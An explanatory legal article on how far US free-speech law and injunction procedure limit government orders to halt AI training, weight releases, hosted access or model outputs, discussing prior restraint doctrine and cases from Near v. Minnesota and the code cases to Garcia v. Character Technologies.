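# Legal limits on halting AI models or their outputs in advance

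## What does it mean to halt an AI system in advance, and who can order it?

A halt order is any command by a government body or court that bars a company from training, releasing or serving an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or bars the model from producing some kind of output. In 2026 American officials issued such orders, wrote one into state law and asked judges for others. The relevant law is mainly that of the United States, where no single rule settles how far the government may go. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits these orders, as do the tests judges apply to requests for emergency orders. An agency also needs authority from a statute passed by Congress.

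A halt comes "in advance" when it takes effect before a court has finally decided that the developer did anything unlawful. This includes blocking the launch of a new model, and also pulling a model that people have used for months if no court has yet ruled against it. Free-speech law draws a similar line. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, a commentary on the Constitution, covers government or court orders that forbid speech before it happens rather than punish it afterwards. It describes the rule against such orders as essentially a limit on restraints that precede a final ruling that the speech is unprotected. On that account, the rule constrains a judge's temporary orders during a lawsuit but not a permanent ban after the speaker has lost.

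### What an order can stop

An order can halt a model's training, the release of its weights, hosted access to it, or a category of its outputs. Training is the long computation in which a model learns. It produces the weights, the numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working copy. If the government stops training, the model never exists. If the developer publishes the weights after training, anyone can download, run, alter and copy them, and a later order cannot retrieve those copies. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can then switch the model off for everyone. An order can also leave the model running and forbid one category of outputs, such as sexual images of real people.

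*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, treats training, weight release and API access as separate points at which the government could require approval. It compares such a system to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration's staged review of drugs.

The burden of an order depends greatly on what it targets. A ban on training blocks everything a model might have produced, useful or harmful, based on a forecast. A ban on one category of outputs takes far less away from users, but it may face a harder constitutional test because it singles out material by what it depicts or says, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that do that.

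### Who can issue one

A legislature can halt an activity by statute. Minnesota has banned AI technology that generates nudified images, and the ban has been in force since August 1, 2026, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a statute binds every company it covers, and nobody first has to prove that a particular company did harm.

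An agency can order a single company to stop if Congress has given it that power. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a license for distributing Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic disabled both models, although the order concerned only access by people who are not US nationals.

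Courts act only when a party asks them to. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general filed such a request against OpenAI on September 28. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the motion asks the court to forbid the company to develop models without third-party guardrails. A motion has no force until a judge grants it, after which anyone who disobeys the resulting order risks punishment for contempt of court.

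Officials can also ask a company to limit a release without ordering it to. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying the company needed none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

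These routes often combine. A 2023 Texas statute requires certain pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages and lets the state's attorney general sue for an injunction and up to $10,000 for each day of violation. In such a case, the legislature authorizes the halt and a judge orders it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the statute in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), one of its recent restatements of free-speech law.

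### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment prohibits Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends this prohibition to the states. It generally restrains only the government, a principle lawyers call state action. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) treats statutes, prosecutions and the informal policies of public institutions as government action. A court's injunction can also violate free speech, even when a private party requested it.

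A company that chooses to delay its own model, or to train it to refuse certain questions, restricts what users can obtain but normally raises no First Amendment problem. It does raise one if an official coerced the company into suppressing someone else's speech. Even a polite request from an official can therefore matter legally, depending on how free the company was to refuse.

A judge asks whether a rule restricts speech before asking whether the restriction is justified. Rules about non-expressive conduct may need no First Amendment justification, even when they apply to a speaker. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), for example, the Supreme Court held that officials could enforce a general public health regulation against premises where books were sold. If a rule does restrict speech, the judge next asks whether it depends on the content of that speech.

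### Content and the levels of scrutiny

A content-based rule targets speech for its subject or message, such as a rule that no model may discuss explosives. A content-neutral rule burdens speech for a reason unrelated to its content, as when a city limits the volume of music at a park bandshell. Judges apply one test to content-based rules, a test of different strictness to content-neutral rules, and a third, very lenient test to rules that restrict no protected speech.

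| Test | Where it usually applies | Interest the government needs | Required fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that target speech for its content | Compelling | The least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules that burden speech; limits on advertising and other commercial speech | Important or substantial | No substantially greater burden on speech than needed |
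| Rational-basis review | Rules that restrict only unprotected speech or non-expressive conduct | Legitimate | A rational connection to that interest |

Although the first two tests sound similar, the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes strict scrutiny as very difficult to satisfy in practice. Restrictions usually fail because they are not tailored closely enough to the government's interest. The Supreme Court has accepted national security and the protection of minors as compelling interests, at least in some settings, and officials are likely to invoke both against an AI model. The government must still show that the danger is real rather than conjectural and, if the restriction is preventive, that it will materially help. That is hard to show when a halt is justified entirely by a prediction.

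The choice of test can decide a case, as the Texas dispute showed. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age-check law, reasoning in part that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and found the law valid. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it burdened adults' access to lawful material only incidentally. The majority wrote that strict scrutiny works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact", meaning that almost every law tested under it is struck down.

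A rule that favors one opinion over another is even harder for the government to defend. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Colorado had imposed such a rule on a counselor who used only conversation. The state's law prohibited counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to express acceptance and support. Colorado argued that it was regulating professional treatment and affected speech only incidentally, but the Court answered that labeling speech as conduct does not make it conduct.

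### The short list of unprotected speech

The government has much more freedom with a few kinds of speech that the Supreme Court has long treated as unprotected. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists eight:

- obscenity, meaning material that as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value;
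- defamation, meaning certain false statements of fact about a person;
- fraud, typically a knowing falsehood about something material that the speaker tells in order to mislead, and that the listener relies on or suffers from;
- incitement, meaning advocacy that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it;
- fighting words, which are likely to provoke an average person to retaliate (the Court has upheld no government action on this ground since 1942);
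- true threats, meaning serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people;
- speech integral to criminal conduct, such as soliciting a crime;
- child sexual abuse material, meaning visual depictions of sexual conduct by actual children.

This list leaves out much of what people fear from AI. There is no general exception for false statements or for information that somebody could misuse. The Court has declined to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty, and in *Chiles* it declined to add speech that a state regards as substandard care. Synthetic images are hard to classify. A sexual image that shows no actual child may be protected unless it is obscene, and as of March 2024 the Court had not squarely decided whether altered images of identifiable minors are protected. The government must also be evenhanded within an unprotected category.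 It may punish threats, for example, but it may not punish only those that express ideas it dislikes.

### Why prevention counts as worse than punishment

American suspicion of advance restraints goes back to English press licensing. Until that system expired in 1695, nobody could lawfully print anything without approval from the state or the church. The Supreme Court regards that practice as the main abuse the First Amendment was meant to prevent.

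Another argument against prior restraint is procedural. A speaker who faces punishment after speaking can contest the charge before any penalty is imposed, and the audience has already heard the speech. The Supreme Court has said the "special vice" of a prior restraint is that it suppresses communication "before an adequate determination that it is unprotected by the First Amendment". If the judge or official is mistaken, the public may never learn what was suppressed.

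The leading early case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), shows that a ban on future speech can be unconstitutional even after a court has ruled on past speech. A state court had issued an injunction against a newspaper after it ran articles tying local officials to gangsters. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the underlying law, which allowed permanent bans on future violations. The majority reasoned that the publisher would have had to clear later issues with the judge to avoid contempt. A final judgment is thus a workable dividing line for "in advance", but a ban that covers words no court has yet examined can still be challenged after that point. Courts presume heavily against prior restraints but do not treat every one as void.

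### From emergency order to final judgment

A lawsuit over these questions can last for years, and judges can issue two kinds of order in the meantime. The quicker one is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which keeps things as they are until a hearing. In a true emergency, a federal judge can issue a TRO *ex parte*, after hearing only one side. According to Florida Justice's summary of the rule, it then lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. To protect the absent side, the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* require the judge to set the next hearing for the earliest possible time and allow the restrained party to move to dissolve the order on two days' notice.

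That next hearing concerns a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side and lasts until the court decides the case. The party asking for either order must show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later judgment could not put right. It must usually also post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful. The final judgment comes after the court rules on the merits, meaning who is right under the law. That judgment may replace the temporary order with a permanent injunction or end the restraint.

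A state can seek an injunction against an AI developer, and a developer can seek one against a state that is about to enforce a ban. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Minnesota's AI nudification ban on July 27, 2026 and asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO) two days later, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge refused the TRO on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps* called the first refusal a narrow procedural loss, and the second was not a final judgment either. The state can enforce its law while the case continues, and xAI planned to appeal, according to Outlook Business, citing Reuters.

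An injunction remains in force during an appeal unless a court grants a stay, an order that pauses a ruling while the appeal runs. In the Texas case, the websites and their allies won a preliminary injunction in 2023 and lost it on appeal in 2024. They asked the Supreme Court to stay the appeals court's ruling, but it refused, so they did not have the injunction's protection while the justices considered the case. The Court issued its decision on June 27, 2025, two years after Texas passed the law, and the case was still about temporary relief.

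Courts outside the United States are not bound by the First Amendment. On March 26, the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) ordered xAI and the social network X to stop generating nonconsensual sexualized images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each company that failed to comply, according to the CADE Project's *Dutch court orders X and Grok to halt AI-generated sexual abuse content*. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works against online sexual abuse, had summoned the companies a month earlier. An American judge considering the same request would have to ask which of those images the First Amendment protects, and whether an order could lawfully forbid them before that question was finally decided.

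## Are model weights, model access and model outputs protected speech?

Every free-speech objection to a halt order depends on whether the order restricts speech. If it does not, neither the stricter First Amendment tests nor the presumption against prior restraints applies. The Supreme Court has not decided this question for AI models, and the answer may differ for training code, weights, hosted access and outputs.

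The closest precedents are three federal appeals court decisions on encryption and copy protection, issued between 1999 and 2001. Each appeals court binds only the federal trial courts in its region, so even a clear holding does not settle the question elsewhere.

### The code cases

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which trained people can read. Software called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. All three cases concerned whether the government could restrict text that people can read and a computer can carry out.

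Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in C source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license to "export" any of the three, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. The Commerce Department took over the rules in 1996 and counted posting encryption code on the internet as an export. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, comparing it to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. The panel struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint.

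The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that source code cannot run until someone compiles it, and that a little functionality does not remove the protection expression otherwise has. She kept the holding narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive and, in a footnote, taking no view on object code. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct, because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Lawyers can still use the opinion's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

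Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but said an electronic version would need a license. The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed its expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court said judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, but the record did not show whether it did in this case, so the court sent the case back.

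The Second Circuit's *Universal v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs so that users can copy the films. After a trial, a judge had ordered the defendants not to post DeCSS on any website or knowingly link to it. The order enforced the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection. The appeals court took a broad view of what can be speech, reasoning that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel and that experienced programmers often read object code. But it distinguished the information a program conveys to people from its capacity to make a computer act, and held that this capacity is not speech. Because Congress had targeted only the capacity, the ban was content-neutral, as a ban on skeleton keys would be even if a few keys were engraved with slogans. The court applied intermediate scrutiny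 and upheld the order.

The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both found expression and function in the same program, rather than sorting programs into protected and unprotected ones. In *Corley*, the government won because it was regulating the function. A developer can therefore lose its case even if the court agrees that its code is speech.

### Training code and the training run

Training code is the easiest of the four objects to classify as protected speech, because engineers write it, other engineers read it, and graduate courses teach the techniques in it. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects such algorithms, and all three code cases support that conclusion when someone wants to publish the code. Mark and Scher are less sure about commercial code, which is company property. Bernstein and Junger were academics trying to share their work, whereas a company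 that keeps its training code secret is not communicating it to outsiders.

An order to stop training forbids a company to run its code but leaves everyone free to publish and discuss it. The Second Circuit noted that a programmer may communicate with a program's user, with another programmer or with the computer, and that the First Amendment never protects communication with the computer. On that reasoning, a training run is conduct, even if the code behind it is speech. The developer has a stronger argument that the order suppresses everything the finished model would have written, but this depends on the model's outputs being speech.

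### Model weights

Weights are harder to classify as protected speech because no person writes them. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not cover them, because engineers do not discuss a model's parameters one by one or use them to convey ideas to each other. The parameters resemble object code in that they instruct a machine, and Mark and Scher state that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*.

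In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected speech. A footnote in the opinion explains that the dispute over Snuffle, an encryption program, involved no object code and that the parties had offered no evidence of object code's expressive uses in cryptography. The Second Circuit later accepted that object code can be speech. Comparing weights to object code therefore helps the government less than Mark and Scher suppose.

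Their factual point holds despite the mistake. The code cases rested on the fact that people read code and learn from it, and nobody reads billions of parameters that way. Mark and Scher add that even specialists largely do not understand how models work inside. A developer could respond with evidence that researchers share weights so that others can examine, test and modify them. Such evidence was important in *Bernstein*, where cryptographers and programmers filed numerous declarations about how they used source code and the government offered nothing to rebut them. The first serious case about weights may depend on a similar record. But Bernstein was also helped by the fact that his Snuffle code omitted a necessary component and could not encrypt anything as it stood, because the majority distinguished the flow of scientific ideas from the export of encryption products. Weights that anyone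 can download and run look much more like a product.

If a court finds that weights convey information to people, *Corley* requires it to ask whether the government is regulating that information or the weights' function. The comparison with DeCSS is weaker on this question, because DeCSS unlocked films, while a language model's function is to produce language. If officials block a release because the model can break into computer networks, their order resembles the DeCSS injunction, and intermediate scrutiny seems the likely test. If they block it because the model gives dangerous answers, they are judging what the answers say, and strict scrutiny becomes a real possibility. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is itself expressive, but they give more weight to the fact that the weights themselves carry no message from one person to another.

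The same difficulty arises with other files that are valuable mostly for what a machine does with them, such as the plans for 3D-printed guns in the Defense Distributed litigation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible advice for a legislature, because such a law could survive whether or not weights are speech.

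### Hosted access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, fought the encryption controls in the 1990s. In 2026 it argued that limits on access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models raise the same constitutional concerns, though it granted that AI models pose new questions. It reasoned that courts have recognized code as a means of conveying ideas, that free expression requires access to the best tools, and that officials can easily abuse export controls that lack clear standards.

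The first reason does not apply well to hosted access. Bernstein and Junger wanted to share code with readers, but Anthropic's customers never see the weights, so an order cutting off their access withholds no code from them. EFF's position fits a ban on publishing weights better than it fits the order EFF was responding to.

The argument about tools is more promising but incomplete, since people use many tools to speak and the government may regulate most of them. The Ninth Circuit said in *Bernstein* that a newspaper cannot attack a building permit law as a prior restraint merely because officials might use it to obstruct a new printing plant, since the law applies to everyone and gives officials little opportunity for censorship. Government lawyers could likewise describe hosted AI as a general service that people use for programming and bookkeeping as well as for reading and writing.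 A developer would reply that an order naming two models is not a general law, and that the service delivers mostly language. The licensing cases strongly support EFF's complaint about unclear standards, but a court reaches that complaint only after finding that the scheme burdens expression.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reasoned that a lawsuit seeking to restrict users' access to a chatbot app raised a free-speech issue only if the chatbot's output was protected speech. Under that approach, hosted access is protected only to the extent that the outputs are, unless a statute adds protection, as the Berman Amendment does for certain cross-border trade in informational materials.

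### Whose speech is an output?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, as Conway said in a footnote. Anyone who defends its outputs as protected speech must therefore identify a person or company whose rights are at stake. That could be the developer, the user who writes the prompt or the reader of the answer.

The developer's claim rests on the choices it makes about training material, tone and what the model should refuse. Its best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state limits on how social media companies moderate posts. In a passage that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted, the majority reasoned that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's speech into its own product. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it shapes a model.

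Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, wrote that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular position carries out a decision people have made. She then asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model decides what counts as hateful. She left the question open, and one justice's concurrence is not a ruling of the Court. Her hypothetical also concerned removing posts, whereas a chatbot composes new sentences, most of which nobody at the company foresaw. Those sentences are even less directly the result of a human decision.

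The theory that a model's outputs are its developer's speech is most convincing for the rules a company writes. If an official ordered a developer to make its model defend a political party, or barred it from letting the model refuse, the order would override a choice made by identifiable people. The theory is weaker for a single unexpected answer. It is also awkward for a company to make this argument while denying responsibility for the same words in a damages suit.

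Mark and Scher prefer to treat outputs as the user's speech. They argue that a person may use a model to amplify a message, just as companies may spend money to amplify political messages. They concede that a painter controls a brush far more closely than a user controls a model, and that burning a flag is expression but accidentally dropping one into a fire is not. They still expect courts to protect what a user deliberately generates, even when the result departs from the request. This approach works well for someone who asks for a leaflet, edits it and hands it out, but badly for someone who asks a factual question and receives an answer they did not know. It also becomes weaker as an AI system does more by itself after a single instruction, because less of the result is the user's own expression.

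The listener's theory does not depend on identifying an author. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that the First Amendment refers to "speech" and does not mention speakers. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who observes that the Supreme Court has protected the words of foreign propagandists and of the dead because audiences benefit from them. The theory suits chatbots, since most people use them to find things out. Mark and Scher object that a sound, such as that of a falling tree, does not become speech just because people hear it.

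Whether a developer relies on its own right to speak or its audience's right to hear could matter for an order aimed at foreigners. In *Bernstein*, the judges held that export limits burdened Bernstein's own right to speak, and said they were not concerned with foreign listeners' right to hear. A developer that relies entirely on its audience's rights may therefore have a weaker case when the excluded audience is abroad.

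Some outputs have no listener. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit discussed *Vartuli*, its earlier case about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers urged customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the court held that the program as marketed did not generate protected speech, even though its signals consisted of words. The signals might have been speech to customers who treated them as advice. An AI agent that sends commands directly to another computer resembles the program as marketed, so a halt limited to such uses would face a weaker First Amendment objection than a halt on conversation.

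### The case against protection

Peter Salib, a law professor, makes the fullest argument against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He mainly argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model generates text. The model has no such rights. The developer has built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many the developer has never considered or would reject, and the person who asks a question does not become the author of the answer. Corporations differ from models because they are associations of people who have rights of their own.

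David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison reach a similar conclusion in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that generative models' outputs are not speech, because speech requires intention and the models have none. They conclude that listeners have no right to receive the outputs, since that right covers only speech.

TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, made the same point to the court in *Garcia* and added a comparison with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created. The comparison is limited because copyright rewards authors, while free-speech law also serves audiences, who can learn from a text without knowing or caring how it was produced.

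These arguments are strong against the developer's claim that each sentence of output is its own speech. They are weaker once a user adopts the words, since a leaflet does not lose protection because software drafted it. But a halt order removes only one means of writing the leaflet, which is a smaller burden than banning it and may lead a judge to apply a milder test. The arguments are also less decisive against the theory that listeners have a right to receive outputs, because the precedents on listeners involved human authors, even if distant or dead, and no court had to decide whether a human author was necessary. Mark and Scher's forecast that outputs will be protected as human speech made with a tool still seems the safer one. Courts have tended to protect new media such as video games, and most judges would find it hard to accept a rule that let officials forbid chatbots to discuss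 an election.

### *Garcia* and the Florida State University suits

The dispute reached court in *Garcia*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became attached to characters on the app Character.AI and killed himself shortly after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the whole case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive.

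Conway agreed with the defendants that a company may assert its users' First Amendment rights, just as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that it was. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how the similarity made "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) expressive. Conway found Barrett's questions in *Moody* instructive and thought the chatbot was closer to the AI tool in Barrett's hypothetical than to an algorithm that carries out a human choice.

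Conway did not hold that AI output is unprotected. The ruling came before either side had presented evidence, left the company free to raise the issue again, and does not bind other judges. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's approach unduly narrow and the reliance on Barrett misplaced. The criticism about Barrett has some merit, because Barrett raised questions about a different kind of tool. But a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that point, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the case has since reportedly settled (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*).

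A court could also avoid deciding whether outputs are speech by directing its order at design features, provided that the order really does concern design. Garcia complained about what the characters said, but also about missing age checks, missing tools for reporting problems and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. In the Garcia order, Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, while some have allowed product claims over the design of an app.

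OpenAI faces similar claims over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one suit, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases, it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says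 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

These claims concern past harm, but a finding that ChatGPT's answers are speech would also help a developer facing a halt order. It would not guarantee a win in either kind of case. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said that even dry information can be speech, but it also listed appeals court decisions that denied protection to instructions for building an explosive device and for breaking the tax laws.

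| Object | Likely protection | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Strong for publishing it; little or none for running it | Appeals courts in two regions have held that code can be speech; the status of a training run is open |
| Weights | Weak; probably intermediate scrutiny at most if the order targets what the model can do, possibly strict if it targets what the model says | Open; the nearest precedents concern object code |
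| Hosted access | The same as for the outputs it delivers | Open; *Garcia* linked the two |
| Outputs | Probably substantial for text that people read or adopt; little for commands that machines carry out | Open; *Garcia* declined to decide, and scholars disagree |

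## When is a halt order a prior restraint, and can one be justified?

If a court decides that an order against an AI developer restricts speech, the government's burden depends heavily on whether the order is also a prior restraint. To justify a prior restraint on national security grounds, the government has had to show that the speech would cause grave harm directly and almost immediately. In 1979, a federal judge found that the government had shown this for a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but no appeals court ruled on whether the judge was right.

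### Which orders count

The U.S. Supreme Court defined prior restraints in *Alexander v. United States* (1993) as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" issued before those communications take place. It called temporary restraining orders and permanent injunctions against speech "classic examples".

A jury convicted Ferris Alexander, who owned more than a dozen shops and theaters dealing in sexually explicit material, of obscenity and racketeering offenses. The trial judge ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander called the forfeiture a prior restraint because it also ended his trade in lawful books and films. The Supreme Court majority disagreed because he could use other money to open a new shop the next day without being held in contempt.

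An order is therefore a prior restraint if it legally forbids future speech, but not if it is a penalty that only makes speech harder. If a chatbot's outputs are speech, an order forbidding a company to serve it is a prior restraint. Confiscating the company's data center as punishment for fraud probably is not one, even if the chatbot stops working. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in Alexander's case, thought this distinction let the government destroy an entire inventory of legitimate expression over a single past offense. But Alexander had received a full trial, and a developer facing a halt in advance has not had one.

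The presumption against prior restraints goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent such restraints, and that the proper remedy for abuse was punishment after publication.

Hughes allowed for exceptional cases. In wartime, a government may stop people from obstructing recruitment or publishing the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. None of this was at issue in *Near*, so the passage was an aside, but judges have used the wartime examples as a standard ever since. Few predictions about AI are as concrete as a sailing date, which is a specific fact about an identifiable ship that an enemy is already waiting to use.

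### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* obtained a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam, none of it more recent than 1968. The government sued to stop them from publishing it. Both trial judges refused to block publication, though temporary orders restrained the newspapers during the appeals. The newspapers won six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Court's joint opinion is only a few paragraphs long and holds that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraints. Each justice also wrote separately, and the tests that lawyers now cite come from those separate opinions.

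| Justices | Position on restraining publication |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | The government may not restrain the press |
| Brennan | Only on proof of an inevitable and immediate disaster, comparable to endangering a ship at sea |
| Stewart and White | Only if disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage; White stressed that Congress had not authorized such injunctions |
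| Marshall | Not in this case, because Congress had refused to give the government this power |
| Burger, Harlan and Blackmun (dissenting) | Keep the restraints in place while the lower courts examine the evidence properly |

Justice Potter Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Under this test, the damage must be nearly certain and impossible to repair. "Direct" excludes harm that arises only through a long chain of later events, and "immediate" excludes harm that might develop over years.

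Justice William Brennan was stricter. The government had argued that publication "could", "might" or "may" harm the national interest, and Brennan answered that no court may restrain the press on "surmise or conjecture", even briefly to give judges time to study the evidence. Justice John Marshall Harlan took nearly the opposite view. He thought judges should check only that the dispute fell within the President's foreign-relations power and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally found that disclosure would do irreparable harm, without reassessing the danger themselves.

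Under Brennan's approach, the government needs its proof before it asks for a temporary restraining order. Under Harlan's, a cabinet secretary's signed statement that a model is dangerous might be enough to hold a release while the case proceeds. Harlan's view did not prevail, but judges still tend to defer to the executive on national security, so a developer cannot be sure that Brennan's test would govern. According to Justia, at least five and perhaps six of the nine justices accepted that a prior restraint on publication could sometimes be constitutional.

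Every justice in the majority except Brennan noted that no statute authorized the government's request. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had twice rejected laws that would have covered what the newspapers did. Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but would not allow an injunction, at least without express and suitably limited authority from Congress. A halt order based on a clear statute would therefore be harder to challenge than the one the government sought in 1971. White also warned that the newspapers could still be prosecuted for publishing, even though they had defeated the injunction. Similarly, a developer that defeats a halt order could still be prosecuted for releasing its model.

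### Grave but unlikely harms

In *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court added a more flexible way to weigh danger. A state trial judge, worried about finding impartial jurors for a murder trial, had barred the press from reporting confessions that the accused made to police and certain other people. The order expired once the court seated a jury, but the justices reviewed it anyway and unanimously ruled against it.

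Chief Justice Warren Burger used a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which Justia describes as a version of the "clear and present danger" test. A judge discounts the gravity of the feared harm by its improbability, then asks whether the result justifies restricting speech as much as is needed to avoid the danger. Under this formula, a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Burger then considered how serious the publicity was likely to be, whether milder measures would have worked, and whether the order would have prevented the harm. The lower courts had hardly examined alternatives such as moving or postponing the trial, and Burger doubted that the order would have protected the jury.

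Anyone who fears a small chance of an AI catastrophe has good reason to prefer Hand's formula to Stewart's test, because a 1% chance fails Stewart's test however terrible the harm, but may satisfy Hand's formula if the harm is large enough. But Burger still required a "requisite degree of certainty" before a court could silence the press, so the gravity of a harm could not entirely make up for doubt that it would occur. He was also considering the fairness of one trial, not mass death. No majority of the Supreme Court has decided how the formula would apply to an extremely unlikely disaster.

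### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent for restraining dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979). That February, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive* magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day after hearing both sides.

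The government had a statute to rely on, which it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Such information is "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created. Mark and Scher note that this applies even to research done outside the government. The Act forbids anyone to disclose the data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it allows the government to seek an injunction.

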